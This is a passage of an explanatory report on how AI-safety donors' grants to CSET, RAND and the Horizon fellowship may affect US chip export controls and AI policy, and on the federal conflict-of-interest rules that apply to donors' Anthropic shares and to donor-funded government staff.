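The same four economists, with Brad Hackinen, then studied what recipients said. For *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), they collected 981,232 comments that organisations sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016, and matched them with foundations' tax returns. Their main sample consists of 892 large companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received corporate grants and commented at least once.

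A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money the year before. The comparison again follows the same company and nonprofit over time, so a shared long-term interest in, say, pipelines cannot explain the difference. For about a tenth of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented on the same rule.

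Using text-analysis software, the economists also found that a company and its grantee worded their comments on a rule more similarly than other pairs did. The similarity was greatest in the year after a donation. The economists checked that the pairs were not using the same vocabulary to argue opposite sides.

When agencies issue a final rule, they publish a discussion of the comments they received. Bertrand and colleagues found that this discussion was more similar to a company's own comment when a recent grantee of the company had also commented. They conclude only that the company gets more of the regulator's attention, not that it gets the rule it wanted.

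The economists offer two explanations. The "comments-for-sale" view is that companies influence nonprofits, which change what they write in return for money. The "comments facilitation" view is that companies select nonprofits that already agree with them on a particular rule and amplify their views by helping them take part. The timing of the donations somewhat weakens the second explanation, because a company would have to notice when a nonprofit's views were closest to its own and donate just then, which the economists concede is possible.

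Corporate funding can leave the public worse off even if the charity believes everything it says. A regulator who sees a company and a charity make the same point will take the charity's comment as independent support. If the regulator does not know that the company helped pay for the comment, the point looks stronger than it is. An earlier version of the paper contained a model in which disclosure can reduce this harm, which supports the reformers' case.

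The paper's case studies include examples of each mechanism:

- Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million, supposedly without conditions, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and afterwards called the scientific evidence "unclear". That looks like influence.
- Mobil's foundation set aside $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda in 1994. An internal document explained that a scientist there produced findings "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". That is selection, in the donor's own words.
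- AT&T's foundation had funded a homeless shelter in Louisiana that later wrote to regulators in favour of AT&T's merger with T-Mobile. The shelter had no obvious reason to hold any view on telephone mergers, so the case is at least amplification and perhaps worse.

Many of these cases became public through leaks, lawsuits or investigations. They show what can happen and give no idea of how often.

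Nonprofits that specialise in research or policy commented more often than others, but a donation had less effect on whether they commented. Bertrand and colleagues call this result marginally significant at best. The smaller effect might mean that think tanks are harder to persuade, or only that they would comment without a donation.

### Why private donors may differ from companies

Companies want specific policy decisions at specific times. An oil refiner stands to gain or lose money when an agency changes a pollution limit, and its foundation can give to a friendly nonprofit in the months before the agency decides. Most grants to CSET and RAND have loose terms, which makes them poorly suited to buying a comment on next month's proposal.

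Corporate grants are also small by comparison. The average grant in the 2020 study was nearly $90,000, and the average foundation had 125 recipients a year. The argument of *Hall of Mirrors* depends on regulators not knowing about the gifts, but CSET's largest donor is on the public record.

A private donor may still want to influence policy. Long before its AI gifts, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $103,000 for a report on legalising marijuana in Vermont. The state had chosen the question itself, in a law that ordered a study without saying who would pay for it. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* gives the "potential for influencing the policy in Vermont and beyond" as one reason for the award. The donor also expected that somebody would write a report in any case and that its money would make the report better.

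Private donors may have more power than companies over grantees that depend on them. A charity that loses a $90,000 corporate grant can usually carry on, but a centre that gets nearly all its money from one donor, as CSET did, might have to close if it lost that donor. A donor with a mission may also care more about a grantee's general outlook than a soft-drink company does. We therefore cannot infer from the corporate results even whether private money would have a larger or smaller effect.

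The study would also be hard to repeat for chip controls, because it needs thousands of public comments on proposed rules, and BIS does not have to collect them.

### What think tank staff say

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, studied 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign policy think tanks. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from makers of nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. They also interviewed analysts and grant managers, and *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* summarises what they heard.

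Outright censorship was rare, but one analyst described a project that ended after a major funder intervened. Another interviewee had worked at a think tank that went bankrupt when a government protected by another country's nuclear weapons stopped funding it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023). The interviewee was sure the government stopped for political reasons.

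Most of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare off funders. A grant manager told the researchers that recipients know they may lose their funding if they are "very disloyal". Guidelines like RAND's, which bar funders from influencing its analysis, do little to stop analysts from censoring themselves by not proposing a report.

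Egeland and Pelopidas thought the third effect mattered most, which is that funders decide which institutions prosper and which questions people are paid to ask. One interviewee said that a funder who controls the questions doesn't need to supply the answers. In this account, funders select and amplify certain work, which is also what critics of the Moskovitz and Tuna grants say about concentrated funding.

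The interviews are good evidence that these things happen. They cannot show how much difference the money made overall, because every think tank in the sample took it, so there was no comparison group. The funders were arms companies and governments with a direct stake in nuclear weapons. One company's grant manager admitted to little interest in the research and said the aim was to improve the company's "brand". A foundation that thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants people to study it has a very different aim.

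Other work on think tanks also leaves cause and effect unclear. The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* found that news outlets rarely mention the arms-industry funding of experts they quote on policies that would benefit the industry. But the best-known think tanks attract both journalists and arms companies, so they might dominate the news even without that funding. Researchers writing in Responsible Statecraft in 2021 had traced millions of dollars from the nuclear weapons industry to think tanks. They said they did not know how the money had influenced the work, partly because think tanks seldom disclose who paid for a particular report.

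### Officials also choose their experts

Even with a donor's money to expand, a think tank can influence policy only if people in government pay attention to its work. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, analysed about 2 million policy documents that think tanks and government bodies published between 1998 and 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on scientific research, they cited think tanks more than any other source, including other parts of government.

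Congressional committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and right-leaning ones under Republican control, most clearly in the House. Think tanks with a clear ideology also favored their own side, citing it about five times as often as the other.

This finding makes it harder to claim that a report caused a policy. If committees look for experts who support what they already want, a citation may reflect the committee's preferences and be weak evidence of the expert's influence. The finding also offers another explanation for why experts echo one another, since think tanks can form like-minded clusters without sharing a donor. However, Kim and colleagues did not study donors, and their documents end before the gifts to RAND began. Chip controls also have supporters in both parties, so a partisan pattern may be weaker on that issue.

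### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Critics cite RAND more than any other example of donor influence. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies working on the most capable models to report their training and the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

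#### What RAND did

RAND contributed to the order. The week before Biden signed it, Matheny said at the internal meeting where he discussed export controls that RAND's analyses had also informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner.

Accounts differ on how much RAND contributed to the executive order. Politico reported in December 2023 that Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist behind that April's licensing proposal, and his colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the reporting requirements. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which relies on Politico, went further, stating that RAND helped draft the final documents. RAND's spokesman described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions and said RAND exists to research important subjects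 and share that research with policymakers.

The order did not give RAND's leaders everything they wanted. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Matheny had recommended licensing advanced AI, both to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. The order required companies to report on their models, but not to get permission to build them.

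Members of Congress soon worried about RAND's role in carrying out the order as well. The order had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to work out how to test AI models for safety. That December, the House Science Committee wrote to the agency with concerns about how research from groups like RAND might affect this work, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

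#### Cruz's letter

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He said the executive order contained "all six" of the policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The official was Alstott, who had testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order.

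Cruz cited the testimony and the order in a footnote but did not say which recommendation matched which provision, so the count of six is his own. If the count is right, Alstott may have persuaded the White House. But if RAND staff were already helping with the order when he testified, he may have been recommending to Congress what he knew the White House was about to do. He had also worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, so he and the officials drafting the order may have agreed about AI before RAND received any of this money.

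The letter says even less about what the donor received in return. It notes that Open Philanthropy, which it wrongly calls the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, gave RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023, but it doesn't identify any recommendation that RAND changed after the gifts.

Much of Cruz's letter concerns a different funder, the federal government. He accused RAND of helping the Biden administration to censor social media and cited two contracts from the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation. If money explains what RAND recommends, federal money is the more obvious candidate. According to the Quincy Institute, the government gave RAND about $1.4 billion from 2019 to 2023, an average of about $280 million a year. The AI gifts of 2023 came to less than 6 per cent of that annual average.

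However, a donor that provides a small share of an institution's funding can still provide most of one department's. Alstott directed RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which has since received millions from the same donor. It would be useful to know who paid for his work and his colleagues' in 2023. Cruz asked RAND to name, by 27 September 2024, everyone who had advised the government on the order and everyone on its staff who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021. The answers might have settled that point, but RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

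#### What the gifts may have changed

In 2023, RAND's spokesman denied that the gifts affected its recommendations about long-term AI dangers. He added that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. No public evidence contradicts his denial, but outsiders would struggle to find any without access to drafts, rejected proposals and project budgets.

The case that donors choose people they already agree with is much better. Open Philanthropy had warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left, and it later gave RAND money to spend at his discretion. It was backing Matheny's judgement at both institutions, and presumably agreed with it.

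The gifts probably also amplified RAND's work, since they paid for a research fund and for training new policy specialists. It is hard to say how much RAND would have done without them, because Matheny could have steered some of its other income towards AI, and the White House could have asked his staff for help anyway.

Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened before they testified.

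### Chip controls and the order of events

Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND came too late to have started the export controls on chips. BIS issued its first sweeping chip rules in October 2022, and the first gift came the following April. When Matheny said in October 2023 that RAND had "informed new export controls", he was probably referring to the update that BIS issued that month. The gifts could have helped RAND contribute to that update, though "informed" could mean anything from supplying a threshold to sending a paper that someone read.

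CSET is a better candidate because its money came earlier. Ben Buchanan, who had led its work on AI and cybersecurity, joined the White House while Matheny was there. Semafor later called him one of the key architects of the chip controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan told the Examiner that he had worked his "entire career" to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that in government he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

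If that account of his career is accurate, his opinions did not come from the donor, though the donor may have given him a more prominent place to express them. The Washington Examiner, which has criticized these grants, accepted that ties to CSET do not show that CSET's donors dictated anyone's views.

Open Philanthropy's early statements do not fit a simple account of donor influence. In 2019 it complained that officials cared too much about technological superiority, yet within a few years a man from CSET, the centre it had paid to launch, was helping to design controls that protect an American lead. Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind, or decided that the controls also make AI safer. Either way, CSET did not consistently promote the view its donor had expressed when funding it.

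### Grantees who disagree and hawks who agree

Some people funded by the donor reject its ideas. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the institute's fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some are sceptical of both. That person was anonymous and had reason to describe the institute favourably, but the newspaper also reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also hosted Horizon fellows.

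On the other side, Horizon's own website said that one fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that another studied the controls at BIS. Nobody has counted how many fellows lean each way, or whether they lean differently from other young technology specialists in Washington. Fellows who doubt the controls are also easier to find than organisations that took this donor's money and then campaigned against the controls. A few dissenters show that agreement is not a condition of every grant, but a donor could tolerate them and still influence what the field as a whole recommends.

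The controls would have had expert supporters without these grants, because national security hawks favour them for military reasons. The donor's influence would be easier to detect in the regulation of American AI companies, where hawks and many effective altruists disagree. A defence analyst who began to recommend licences for American developers soon after receiving a grant would be much stronger evidence of influence than one who recommended keeping chips from China. Alstott and Matheny did favour licences, but both had worked on AI policy in government before the gifts to RAND.

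It is hard to assemble a group of chip hawks who have no connection to the donor. Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act, had a Horizon fellow in his office, and his staff did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow helped shape the bill. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies keeps its donors secret, so a connection can't be ruled out.

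## Whether donor investments and donor-funded government staff create conflicts of interest

In the everyday sense, a conflict of interest is a private interest that could bias an official's or adviser's judgement, whether or not anyone acts on it. Critics of the Moskovitz and Tuna grants point to two such conflicts. The donors invested in Anthropic, an AI company that supports chip export controls, and organisations they fund have supplied staff to government offices that work on those controls. The legal definition is much narrower and excludes most of what the critics describe.

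### What federal law forbids

The main criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars executive branch employees from working personally and substantially on a government matter that will affect their own finances. The ban also covers matters that will affect the finances of the employee's spouse, minor child or business partner, of any organisation the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, or of anyone with whom the employee is discussing a job. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

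The regulation that explains the statute, summarised in the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), requires the matter to have a "direct and predictable effect" on the employee's financial interest, which means a close causal link between the two. Employees with such an interest must recuse themselves from the matter unless the government grants a waiver or an exemption applies. The ban also covers temporary advisers known as special government employees (NIH, *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, 2009). David Sacks was one of these, and in 2025 the White House gave him waivers to advise on cryptocurrency and AI while he still held some investments in those fields.

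A chip export rule is the kind of matter the statute covers, because it affects an identifiable group of companies.

| Official's connection | Must the official stay out of a chip export rule? |
|---|---|
| Owns $100,000 of Nvidia shares | Yes, without a waiver |
| Is married to someone who owns them | Yes, without a waiver |
| Is on leave from a university whose research centre a donor funds | Usually not |
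| Used to work for that university | Usually not |
| Sits on the board of a foundation that owns Anthropic shares, and helps to manage its investments | Yes, without a waiver, if the rule would directly and predictably affect Anthropic |

Another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 209, forbids anyone but the government from paying executive branch employees for doing their government jobs. Exceptions let special government employees keep an outside salary and let officials stay in a former employer's pension plan. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 creates another exception by letting staff of universities and some nonprofits work in a federal agency for up to two years, renewable for two more, while their home institution continues to pay them.

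The impartiality rule is an administrative standard with no criminal penalty, and it concerns matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or one company's licence application. Officials should normally stay out of such a matter if someone they worked for in the past year is a party to it and a reasonable person would question their impartiality. In an ethics agreement on file with the Office of Government Ethics, one official promises to recuse himself case by case whenever a reasonable person who knew the facts would question his impartiality, unless he first gets permission. A general rule on chip exports has no specific parties, so this standard would rarely keep anyone from working on one.

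These rules barely address donors to an official's former employer. Suppose Georgetown University employs a White House adviser, Open Philanthropy funds the adviser's research centre, and Moskovitz, who finances Open Philanthropy, owns shares in Anthropic. Section 208 treats Georgetown's financial interests as the adviser's own, but not those of its donors.

A chip rule also has no predictable effect on Georgetown's income. The link between a rule the donor liked and another grant is too uncertain for the statute, because the grant would depend on a later decision by the donor. If the donor promised the adviser a grant in return for the rule, the offence would be bribery. An agency's ethics officer could still use the reasonable-person standard to keep the adviser away from, say, a contract with Anthropic, but the officer would have to know about the donor's shares, and donors don't have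 to report them.

These laws don't apply to the donors, who hold no public office, or to think tank researchers. The donors' shares could therefore create a conflict of interest only in the everyday sense.

### How much of Anthropic the donors own

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who also funds AI policy research, led Anthropic's first large fundraising round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz was a major investor in the round and that Matheny and a colleague left CSET for the White House at about the same time.

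Accounts differ on how Moskovitz held the shares. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that he invested through Open Philanthropy. The Examiner writes that he transferred his stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Examiner's account is more likely, because Forbes also reported a transfer that year, which would have been unnecessary if the charity already owned the shares.

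Nobody outside the family seems to know how large the stake is. Forbes valued it at about $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated it at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, as Protos reported. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, 0.8 per cent would have been about $3 billion, far more than the earlier estimate.

The gap between the two estimates widened when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The stake was then worth around $2 billion if the $500 million figure was right and the stake grew with the company, or about $12 billion if the donors own 0.8 per cent. On the day trading began, The New York Times' *Dustin Moskovitz, an Early Anthropic Investor, Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) reported that the investment was paying off but was not making Moskovitz happy.

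It is also unclear who holds the shares. Moskovitz says they are "entirely in our foundation", which most readers would take to mean Good Ventures. Forbes described the recipient only as a nonprofit vehicle, and Alexander Berger says it was not Coefficient Giving. Protos did not find Anthropic named in Good Ventures' latest tax return, which reported $10.1 billion in assets, but this proves little because the foundation names its public stocks and groups its private investments together. Anthropic now trades publicly, so if Good Ventures still holds the shares at the end of June 2027, its return for that year should list them by name. That return will be due in November 2027, or in May 2028 with an extension.

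Tallinn's stake is better documented. He invested about $60 million in total, some of it in a 2022 round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports a Forbes estimate that he owns 1.15 per cent, worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, or about 260 times what he paid. That would be roughly three-quarters of his fortune. Like other early shareholders, he cannot sell for several months.

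Tallinn is the clearer case of an ordinary conflict of interest because the shares appear to be his own, held through his investment company. He also funds organisations that study or advocate chip controls, including RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. He has acknowledged a different tension, telling the Wall Street Journal that it was good to have a company so focused on safety but that backing one also spread the technology he feared.

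### Family ties and trusteeships

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He helped to run the main private funder of AI policy research while she helped to run an AI developer, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had later joined Anthropic too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each of the company's seven co-founders, including Amodei, owned about 1.8 per cent of it. The Karnofsky household's financial interest in Anthropic was therefore probably much larger than Moskovitz's.

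If Open Philanthropy had been a federal agency, section 208 would have kept Karnofsky out of decisions with a direct effect on Anthropic, because the law treats a spouse's shares as the official's own. Private grant-makers have to set their own rules. Coefficient Giving's current policy requires staff who investigate grants to declare their partners' financial interests, but outsiders cannot see the declarations or check who stepped aside.

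Several think tank leaders have helped oversee Anthropic without owning any of it. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep its board from serving only shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake, who would gain the power to choose most of the directors within four years. Matheny, by then head of RAND, was one of the original five.

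In the autumn of 2023, while Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, RAND was helping the White House with an executive order that would bind companies like Anthropic. He also told his RAND staff that their work had informed new chip controls. He resigned from the trust that December. The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that he left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work.

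Matheny had left government in 2022 and had no shares, so section 208 did not apply. But trustees have a duty to see that the company succeeds in its mission, so they are not entirely disinterested advisers on rules for the company. His resignation suggests that he or Anthropic saw the problem, but he resigned only after the order and the October 2023 chip rules appeared.

Others have since held the same two roles. Richard Fontaine joined the trust while running the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that publishes research on AI and China. Anthropic stressed his national security experience and said that trustees have no financial stake. In January 2026 the trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and chairman of the Hewlett Foundation, an earlier donor to CSET. Anthropic (2026) announced at the same time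 that Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, had finished his term.

### Whether chip controls help Anthropic

Soon after President Trump took office in 2025, Anthropic wrote to his administration, calling the export controls important for national security and urging it to keep them. The Examiner treats this as a sign that the donors' charitable goals and their financial interest in Anthropic were aligned. That argument holds only if the controls make Anthropic more valuable, and there are good reasons to think they do.

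Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, often with cheap models that customers can download and run themselves. Having fewer chips makes it harder for those developers to catch up. Anthropic also buys a lot of computing power. It needed about $70.7 billion to meet its commitments for the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion for those running to the end of 2030, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. When factories cannot meet demand, chips sold to China leave fewer for American buyers. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority.

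The controls can also hurt Anthropic. Restrictions on data centres abroad can limit where its cloud providers build, and China can retaliate by withholding minerals that chipmakers need. Nvidia, the largest corporate opponent of the controls, loses sales because of them, but it now also owns part of Anthropic, the best-known AI developer that supports them. Nvidia bought $10 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic went public, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought smaller amounts alongside Microsoft. At the offer price, Nvidia's purchase came to about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic, close to the highest estimate of the stake held by Moskovitz and Tuna.

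On balance the controls probably help Anthropic, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. If a chip rule raised the company's value by 1 per cent, or $15 billion, a 0.8 per cent stake would gain $120 million, which is more than Open Philanthropy committed to CSET between 2019 and 2021.

The order of events makes profit an unlikely motive for the early grants. Open Philanthropy gave CSET its first $55 million in January 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. The Biden administration imposed the first sweeping chip controls in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released Claude to the public. At the time of the 2021 investment, Tallinn did not think Anthropic would make money, according to CNBC's sources, as cited by NDTV Profit.

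The timing does not rule out a conflict of interest in the 2025 and 2026 grants, because the donors' shares were already worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more when they made those grants. By then they had two reasons to favour the controls, fear of dangerous AI and a stake in a company that the controls benefit, and their conduct would look the same whichever reason motivated them.

### Whether giving the shares away removes the conflict

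Transferring the shares to a private foundation removes the most obvious problem, because the donor cannot take the gift back and heavy penalty taxes apply if the foundation's money goes to its founders.

Holding the shares in a foundation does not remove the interest altogether. When Anthropic's share price rises, the foundation has more to give away. Its founders presumably care about that because, unlike most people, they would rather have another billion dollars for charity than for themselves.

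Under Section 208, an official's financial interests include those of a charity he serves as a director or trustee, even though he cannot spend the charity's money on himself. The regulations exempt an unpaid board member of a charity that owns publicly traded shares, provided that the member has no part in choosing investments and the charity has no other close tie to the company. Someone who bought the shares, gave them to the foundation and helped to direct it would not easily qualify for that exemption.

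The foundation could go further by selling the shares once the sales restrictions end and investing the proceeds broadly. It would then gain little from any policy that favoured Anthropic in particular. Neither Moskovitz nor Tuna appears to have announced such a plan.

Even a sale would leave Coefficient Giving with a newer problem, because it may handle donations from Anthropic's founders and employees. The company's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Their pledges are not legally binding. Many employees also expect to give, though most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two organisations likely to handle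 most of the new money.

A grant-maker that hopes to advise these donors has a stake in Anthropic's success, even if it owns no shares, and a reason not to offend the people who run the company. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said he did not think his organisation had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, but he did not say how it would handle policy grants that affect Anthropic once the company's shareholders become clients.

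Some activists think donors' investments already influence their grants. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic and refusing to fund her organisation for that reason. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, reported the accusation without offering evidence for or against it. A funder might also turn down PauseAI because it thinks protest is ineffective or disagrees with a halt. The accusation would be stronger if Coefficient Giving had refused a group that criticised Anthropic but whose work it otherwise approved of.

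### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technical specialists to work in government, which raises a more direct question about conflicts of interest than donors' shares do. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

Horizon looks mainly for people with a background in AI or biotechnology who would accept a public servant's salary in the long run. It trains them part-time, mostly online, for about ten weeks in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. The fellows then talk to think tanks, agencies and congressional offices that might host them. If a fellow and a host both agree, Horizon funds a full-time placement of one or two years. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year and a health insurance allowance, while recent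 graduates received $70,000.

Published totals of Horizon's placements are incomplete. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving and recommends Horizon to them, counts more than 50 fellows placed and says everyone who finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Its undated page refers to Antony Blinken as secretary of state, so the figures are from January 2025 or earlier. The Washington Examiner reported in November 2025 that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments.

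The fellow at BIS studied whether export controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology. Both he and the fellow who worked on the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee received offers to stay in government, the outcome the programme's organisers hope for. The donors' money can therefore affect who holds a government job long after the funding ends.

Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that the AI industry was putting its staff into Congress, where they might write new laws for the industry, and called this "a conflict of interest." A fellow would have a conflict in the everyday sense if they felt loyal to the people funding their salary and those people had a stake in the bill. But Horizon's fellows are not industry employees on loan, though some used to work for large AI companies. Zwetsloot replied to a similar concern that former employees are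 sometimes the companies' harshest critics.

Horizon leaves each fellow's work to the host office and says it does not screen applicants for their opinions. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want "specific policy outcomes". That policy would exclude a donor who offered money for a fellow to work on the GAIN AI Act, but Horizon could still accept money from one who wanted more people in government who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, which is closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted when it incubated the programme.

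### Which rules cover the fellows

The IPA covers executive agencies, federal courts and a few support bodies such as the Library of Congress. Its definition of a federal agency does not include the offices of senators and representatives or congressional committees. The Examiner is therefore right that the act lets nonprofits pay fellows working "in the president's administration", but wrong that it lets them pay fellows "working in Congress".

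A fellow on loan to an agency such as BIS under the act signs a written agreement with the agency and the home institution. The agency may reimburse the home institution for all, some or none of the fellow's salary. The fellow counts as an agency employee under section 208 and so must stay out of matters that would directly affect the home institution's finances. If Horizon is the home institution, the fellow could not work on a contract with Horizon but could work on a chip rule that Horizon's donors want.

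Section 208 does not cover Congress at all, because it applies only to the executive branch, as the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994) notes. Fellows there come under each chamber's own ethics rules:

- House guidance allows an outside organisation to pay a fellow, but the office must not assign work that benefits the organisation, directly or indirectly, except by adding to the fellow's knowledge.
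- A fellow who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and the fellow's supervisor must report the outside pay to the ethics committee. The code forbids staff to use their position to advance a bill whose main purpose is to enrich themselves or a small group.

The House rule comes closest to what Stretton wants, but the guidance refers only to the sponsoring organisation, not to that organisation's donors. Work on export controls brings Horizon no obvious benefit, but it might benefit a Horizon donor who owns shares in Anthropic. If the rule covered donors, hardly any Horizon fellow could work on AI in the House, which would defeat the purpose of the fellowship. Disclosure would be less drastic, for instance through a public list of each fellow's office, pay and ultimate funders.

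The Senate rule is relevant to the GAIN AI Act because Senator Jim Banks's office has not said whether its Horizon fellow helped shape the bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's staff also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office to draft letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

A fellow with no shares in chip or AI companies could have drafted the whole bill without breaking the Senate code. It would still be useful to know whether a donor-funded fellow wrote the bill's details, because AI developers stood to gain from it. Even if one did, that would not show that the donor supplied the idea. Banks has long taken a hard line on China and had his own staff, and Warren shared his suspicion of Nvidia despite agreeing with him on little else.

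### Ben Buchanan's move to the White House

Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. There he used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, a former CSET colleague who later helped design the chip controls. The Examiner obtained the records through a freedom of information request and published them in April 2026. It presented them as showing that a nonprofit funded by an Anthropic investor had shaped federal policy.

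According to the records, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed the university at the end of every month. This weakens the charge, because taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work there. A Horizon fellow whose salary comes from donated money would be a better example of a donor-funded official.

Even with reimbursement, an official can have indirect ties to a donor. Buchanan was on leave from his professorship and could expect to return to Georgetown, where Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of CSET's work. The Examiner puts Open Philanthropy's funding for the centre at $97 million from 2019 to 2021, a total that appears to omit an $8 million grant from January 2021. An official in that position might consider his old centre's main donor when making decisions. The law does not treat that as a conflict,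 and a regulation specifically allows officials on leave from a university to work on general policy that affects universities as a class.

The impartiality rule fits Matheny's part in the hiring more closely. An IPA assignment is an agreement between specific parties, and one of them was Georgetown, his recent employer. If he arranged the assignment within a year of leaving Georgetown, he should have considered whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality, and perhaps asked an ethics official for permission. The Examiner does not report whether he did either. It asked RAND for a comment from him but published none.

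The newspaper also confuses two chip rules. It describes Buchanan's part in restricting exports to China, then notes that Anthropic asked Trump to keep the controls and that his administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". That rule was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The controls on China, which began in October 2022, have changed many times but are still in force. Anthropic wrote to Trump more than two years after those controls began, so its letter is poor evidence that Buchanan wrote them with the company in mind.

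Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and that Congress passed the IPA to bring academics with technical knowledge into government. He also pointed out that Trump has used the act to hire AI experts. Nothing in the published records is inconsistent with his account. They show an official with professional ties to a donor's grantee, which the law permits for someone in his position.

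### Senator Cruz's letters and the missing records

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department to ask how the agencies had carried out more than 100 tasks under Biden's executive order on AI when the White House reported only 150 new AI hires. He suspected that the agencies had filled the gap with staff paid by outside groups. The Senate Commerce Committee announced the letters in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

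Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, asking for a list of everyone working there under the IPA and similar programmes, with each person's title, office, duties and written agreement. He gave the department two weeks to reply. He relied partly on a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). From that report and earlier ones about Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, he concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside".

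The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Moskovitz had invested in an AI company and donated to the organisation that paid the fellows, but neither he nor Horizon was a large AI company. Cruz also wrote that the programme gave agencies talent "at no cost", which was not true of Buchanan. In a footnote, the letter names Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at a Commerce Department institute, because he once worked at OpenAI. It does not mention that he had more recently been an Anthropic trustee, a role he left that April to take the government post.

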